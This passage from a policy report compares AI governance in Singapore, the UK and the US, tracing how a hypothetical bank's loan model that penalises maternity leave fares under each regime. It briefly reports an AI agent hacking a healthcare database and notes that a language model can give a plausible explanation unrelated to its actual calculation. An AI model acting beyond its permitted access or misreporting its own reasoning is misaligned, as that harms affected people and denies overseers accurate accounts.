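| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act | Targets digitally faked or manipulated content about candidates during elections |
| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | Sets up a commission to deal with online harms, including harassment that uses AI |

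In the hiring example, the Workplace Fairness Act would matter more than the company's passing score to a rejected woman of 50, because the Act protects against discrimination by age as well as sex. The election law is stricter than anything in the AI frameworks. Singapore also regulates diagnostic software as a medical device.

These laws leave large gaps in what organisations must do before harm occurs. None of the five requires an employer to test a hiring model before using it. In July 2026 the MP Alex Yeo asked what would make a high-risk use of AI warrant regulation, and whether the government would require human oversight of fully automated decisions. MDDI (2026) answered that regulation depends on how organisations use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work, but it did not commit either way on human oversight. It added that sector guidelines may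 not be "for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy, and cited guidelines for healthcare and the financial regulator's draft guidelines on AI risk as examples.

Another MP, Sylvia Lim, had asked in May what would turn the framework for agents into enforceable standards. MDDI (2026) replied that organisations should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and that it would keep monitoring how each sector used agents, but it did not say what would lead it to make the standards enforceable. A company that ignored the advice about human review would therefore not breach the framework, though it might break a law if somebody came to harm.

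Ministers have sounded more open to change since the summer's hacking incidents. In September Teo said AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). In October, after an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian healthcare database, MPs asked how well protected Singapore was. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) quotes a minister as saying that existing rules apply to agents and that officials are reviewing how to strengthen them. But MDDI had given MPs almost the same answer a year earlier.

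### Whether good records make AI safer

The frameworks are cheap to follow. AI Verify's software is free, and a small company can complete the process checks in a spreadsheet. IMDA can also revise its advice quickly. It updated the framework for agents after four months, while Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will take more than three years to come into full operation.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches AI Verify's checks with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, so a company that has documented who is responsible for its AI system can use the same evidence for both. This is valuable to a small country whose companies sell abroad and buy most of their models from foreign developers. Those developers might not adapt a product to rules that applied only in Singapore.

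The government says it prefers guidelines because testing standards and technical safeguards are still developing (MDDI). The hiring example supports this. The model would have satisfied a law that required employers to pass the four-fifths rule for women, and the employer could have cited that law in its defence.

Critics can answer, using the same example, that records show only that a company was diligent, and a diligent company can still deploy a harmful system. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety cases. A neat report may even do harm if a buyer mistakes it for proof of safety. Because the frameworks are voluntary, the most careless companies can also keep no records.

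Defenders of Singapore's approach can fairly answer the first part of this criticism by pointing out that the government does not rely on paperwork alone. AI Verify includes technical tests, and the starter kits deal mostly with testing. Records also help after something goes wrong. If the older women complained, an investigator could use the audit trail to see which applicants the model had rejected and who had approved the model. PDPC recommends documentation partly because it helps an organisation respond to challenges from individuals and regulators.

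The reply does not work for companies that keep no records. The frameworks also do not entitle a rejected applicant to see an AI Verify report, even if one exists. For high-stakes uses, Singapore could require records but leave their contents flexible. An employer would have to test its hiring model, keep the results and show them to a regulator on request, but could choose a measure that suited its applicants. Careful companies already keep such records, so they would have little extra to do.

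## A bank loan model under the three countries' rules

The UK, the United States and Singapore are more alike in what their supervisors expect of banks than in their general AI policies. In all three countries, supervisors license banks, inspect their records and can restrict their business, whereas an employer in Singapore can ignore the voluntary AI frameworks at little risk. Bank supervisors had also dealt with statistical lending models for years before machine learning arrived. However, the rights of a customer refused a loan by a model differ considerably by country.

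### The bank and its model

A hypothetical international bank with a subsidiary in each of the three countries wants to decide on personal loans within a minute. It rents a frontier model that reads applicants' bank statements and turns them into a few measures, such as how steady their income is. A conventional model, which the bank trained on its past loans, combines these measures with credit records to estimate the chance of default. The software approves applicants whose estimated risk is below 6 per cent and refuses the rest, with no employee reviewing ordinary applications.

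One applicant is a graphic designer who took eight months off after having a baby and has earned steadily for a year since. The frontier model classes her income as unstable because of the gap. The second model then puts her risk at 8 per cent, and the software rejects her application. Neither model uses her sex, and nobody meant to penalise mothers. But in each city, where 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply every year, the system approves 60 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women.

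A real bank that gave software this much freedom would be unusual. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 75 per cent of British financial firms used AI, but only 2 per cent of reported uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The reliance on a supplier is more typical, since a third of the uses came from third parties. Nearly half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

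### Launching in London

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the London bank's financial soundness, and the FCA supervises how it treats customers. The bank doesn't need approval from either regulator before launching the loan model.

The PRA sets out its main expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The statement's five principles would apply to the loan system roughly as follows.

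1. Identification and classification: the bank lists both models in an inventory and ranks them by complexity and by how much depends on them.
2. Governance: the board approves the bank's approach to model risk, and a named senior manager takes responsibility for it.
3. Development and use: staff record the data, the design choices, the test results and the known limits.
4. Independent validation: people who did not build the system try to find its faults before launch and at intervals afterwards.
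5. Mitigation: the bank limits or adjusts the system where it is weak, and keeps a fallback.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, says in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that the PRA wrote the principles to apply to any technology but deliberately included factors relevant to AI. In October 2025, the PRA and banks' chief risk officers discussed how to apply the principles to machine learning, including how to explain and validate such models.

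The frontier model is the hard part to validate, because its developer will probably not show the bank its training data or inner workings. Validators can still test its behavior by taking several hundred bank statements, making a copy of each with an eight-month gap in income, and measuring how much the gap changes the result. This test would reveal the designer's problem before launch, but only if someone thought to check for career breaks. The bank would need to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model.

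The Senior Managers and Certification Regime determines who is personally answerable. A bank's senior managers need the regulators' approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban that manager, but only if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank must also certify every year that less senior staff whose work could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

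A manager can be liable for supervising a supplier poorly. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. The manager responsible for the loan system would need to show that she had asked for the validation results and acted on them.

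The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm Linklaters, in *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*, says this could push firms to tell customers about their use of AI and ensure it does not discriminate. The duty continues after launch, so the London bank should compare results for different groups of applicants and look into a gap as large as the one between men and women. Customers cannot sue under the duty, which leaves enforcement to the FCA.

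### A refusal in London

If the refusal relied on information from a credit reference agency, the bank must tell the designer and name the agency. The letter does not have to give reasons for the refusal. Because software alone made the decision, data protection law lets her ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If the bank stands by its refusal, she can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

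She may also have a claim under the Equality Act 2010. A practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the bank can show it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about whether the bank could have avoided them with less harm to women.

The bank cannot settle this from its records, because the people it refused have no repayment history with it. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose it does so, and then measures applicants' income only from their return to work. Approvals of women rise from 45 to 56 per cent, which means 550 more loans a year. If 4 per cent of those borrowers default, at a cost of £3,000 each, the bank loses £66,000. If the other 528 bring in £400 each, it earns £211,200. The old measure disadvantaged women and cost the bank about £145,000 a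 year in lost profit, so it would be very hard to defend as proportionate.

The bank could also lose access to the frontier model. An American order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers for more than two weeks. The bank would therefore need a fallback, such as a simpler scoring model or staff who can read statements.

In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the whole financial system. The financial regulators then directly oversee the services it provides to banks. Breeden confirmed in April 2026 that the Treasury was gathering evidence but had not yet designated any company. Designation would not help the designer anyway, because the regime protects financial stability, and a reliable model can still class maternity leave as unstable income.

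### The dispute over "wait and see"

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait and see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee wanted the FCA to give firms practical guidance on consumer protection and senior managers' accountability for AI. It also called for stress tests of shocks caused by AI, and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

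All three authorities rejected the description in replies that the committee published in April. According to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026), they said that existing rules already applied to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. Breeden listed years of work, including surveys, meetings with firms and studies of how AI could destabilise markets. She partly agreed with the committee on stress tests. The Bank was already studying AI scenarios and would use them to inform its broader tests.

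The FCA could also point to AI Live Testing, a scheme that began in 2025 and lets firms try AI systems on real customers with the regulator's support. Its first participants included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The hypothetical bank could use it to work out which groups of applicants to compare and how large a difference between them should stop the launch. But the scheme is voluntary, and a bank with a weak model has little reason to join.

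Before it replied to the committee, the FCA had also asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to lead a longer-term review, which it published in July 2026. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) concluded that the overall framework was sound. The firms that contributed wanted clarity on how to comply with the accountability model for senior managers as automation increased, but none wanted to change the model. Mills describes a spectrum of human roles, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who sets limits and monitors results. The invented bank's staff are observers, and Mills warns that accountability becomes harder to trace towards that end of the spectrum.

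The authorities were right that a London bank already has to validate its models, name a responsible manager and monitor its customers' outcomes, but the committee was also right that "reasonable steps" is a vague standard for a manager whose supplier changes the model several times a year. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. Such examples would help that manager more than another general principle would.

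### New York

For 15 years American banks followed guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7, which became a reference for supervisors abroad. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. Its advice is similar to the UK's. Banks should keep an inventory of their models, put most effort into the ones that matter most, generally validate a model before first use, and keep checking it against real results. They should also validate what they buy from suppliers.

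The new guidance is weaker than SS1/23 in two ways. The agencies promise that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They also expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the ground that both are new and changing fast. The guidance therefore covers the conventional model that estimates the risk of default, but not the frontier model that reads the statements, where the designer's problem begins. A careful validator would still find the problem, because checking the conventional model includes checking the quality of its inputs, and the agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. But a bank could leave the frontier model out of its validation and still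 claim to have followed the guidance in full. The consultancy CRA reports in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

Unlike a bank in London, an American bank does not have to name in advance one senior manager who answers to the regulator for its models. The US guidance recommends clear roles, and the agencies can fine or ban individuals for serious misconduct.

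A customer who is refused a loan learns more about the reasons in New York than in London. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its regulations, the bank must notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must either give her the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell her she can ask for them. Stating that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, warned lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving reasons.

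To find the reasons, the bank has to work out which facts changed the result. Suppose a typical approved applicant has a 4 per cent risk of default, and the designer's is 8 per cent. The bank might attribute 2.5 of the 4 extra percentage points to the gap in her income, 1 to card debt and 0.5 to a short credit history. The letter should then start with the income gap, so that the designer can see the mistake at once and send proof of her maternity leave. The bank should not rely on the frontier model's own explanation of the refusal, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with the actual calculation.

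Her prospects are worse if she challenges the pattern behind her refusal. American lawyers call a neutral practice that harms one group more than another "disparate impact". In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining for disparate impact that July, and in November the consumer bureau moved to remove the concept from its fair-lending rules. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, but that doesn't help her because nobody at the invented bank intended to discriminate.

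States have continued to bring cases. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that the company had not tested for this. New York's Human Rights Law bans sex discrimination in lending. The Supreme Court ruled in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) that the state's attorney general can sue national banks to enforce fair-lending law. But the attorney general would first have to learn of the problem, and the same ruling prevents state officials from demanding a national bank's records without going to court.

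### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes generative AI and agents, so the guidelines cover both the frontier model and the conventional one.

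Little of this binds the bank yet. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions should meet the sections on oversight and risk management from October 2027, and have until October 2028 to meet those on life cycle controls for AI systems and on their own capabilities. MAS will also consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

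The draft already contained the main steps. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) describes an accurate, up-to-date inventory of every AI use, followed by controls that depend on the risk. The bank decides how strict the controls should be by giving each use a materiality rating, which the draft based on the use's impact, its complexity and how much the bank relies on it. The loan system would rate highly on all three because it decides who can borrow, validators cannot fully inspect the frontier model, and no employee checks ordinary refusals.

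A high rating calls for stricter controls from design to retirement, in areas such as data, fairness, explainability and auditability. For the loan system, these could include a test on career breaks, a record of every refusal and a rule for when to switch the model off. MAS had seen similar practices in a review of selected banks, which it described in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (MAS, 2024). Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* lists independent validation or peer review before deployment among them, with the choice depending on the stakes. In March 2026 a group of 24 financial firms added a handbook with case studies, giving the bank examples to copy before the guidelines take effect.

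The board and senior management must oversee AI risks and make clear who is accountable for them. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that banks remain responsible for third-party AI in their services. Under separate MAS guidelines, in force since 2021, financial institutions should identify the senior managers responsible for each core function.

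Ignoring MAS guidelines is not in itself an offence, but banks have good reason to follow them, because MAS considers compliance when it assesses a bank's risk and has strong powers to act on that assessment. After repeated outages in 2023 at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS required it to hold about S$1.6 billion in extra capital and barred non-essential changes to its IT systems for six months. DBS also cut its chief executive's variable pay.

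The designer gets much less from Singapore's system. Non-binding principles that MAS published in 2018 suggest giving customers, on request, a clear explanation of the data behind an automated decision and how it affected the result, as well as a way to request a review. She can get a free credit report after a refusal, which would help if the credit bureau had made an error, but her problem is in how the bank's model treats her income. Singapore's new anti-discrimination law covers employment, not loans, so unequal approval rates would not by themselves give her a legal claim.

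### The three cities side by side

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Question | London | New York | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the bank do before launch? | Validate both models and check outcomes for customers | Comply with fair-lending law; validation is recommended, for the conventional model only | No AI-specific rule in force; MAS already encourages validation |
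| What goes on file? | Inventory, ranking, tests, limits | Much the same, but the frontier model may be missing | Much the same, expected in stages by October 2028 |
| Who is personally answerable? | A named senior manager, whom regulators can fine or ban | Nobody named in advance | Senior managers whom the bank identifies under non-binding guidelines |
| What does the refused customer learn? | The credit agency's name if relevant; an explanation if she asks | The specific main reasons, at once or if she asks | An explanation if she asks and the bank follows the principles |
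| What if the model is biased? | Ombudsman, court claim or FCA action | Little federal interest; possible state action | MAS may press the bank; no discrimination claim |
| What if the supplier fails? | The bank must cope; designation of the supplier is possible | The bank must cope | The bank must cope |

A careful bank could use nearly the same documentation in all three countries. It would include an inventory of models, a rating for each one, an independent validation and regular monitoring. The bank would remain responsible for the part of the model it bought. The hypothetical bank might not need separate files. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* reports that the MAS draft allowed local branches and subsidiaries of foreign institutions to use their parent's framework.

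The three countries' rules are more alike than the labels "safety-first", "market-led" and "documentation-focused" suggest. All three supervisors rely heavily on documentation, set general aims that banks adapt to their own risks, and put their main expectations for models in guidance rather than law. The main difference is how much trouble a bank can expect if it ignores the guidance, and the American agencies have deliberately threatened the least.

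A weakness of all three sets of guidance is that supervisors developed model-risk rules mainly to protect banks. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". In the invented case, fairness happened to be profitable. If the extra 550 loans had lost the bank a little money, the old system would have been biased but financially sound, and a validator who looked only for losses would have passed it. The designer would then have depended on discrimination law, which is strongest for her in London and absent in Singapore. MAS includes fairness among its controls, however, so it might still object on her behalf.

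The best arrangement for the customer would combine the reasons that lenders must give in New York with the remedies available in London. Specific reasons would let her correct a mistake in days, and a free ombudsman would help if the bank rejected her complaint. British regulators could require such reasons at little cost to an international bank, which already has to work them out for its American customers. Smaller British lenders would have to develop a way of doing so from scratch, but a lender that cannot tell why its model refuses people should probably not be using it.

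The designer could also try another bank, the usual remedy for a bad lending decision, but this works less well if the other banks rent the same frontier model. Suppose each of three banks wrongly refuses 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will refuse only 1 such applicant in 1,000. If they share a model that causes the same errors at each bank, all three could refuse as many as 1 in 10. Each bank's validators would see only their own 10 per cent, which is why Mills recommends that the FCA monitor shared models across the whole market as well as firm by firm.
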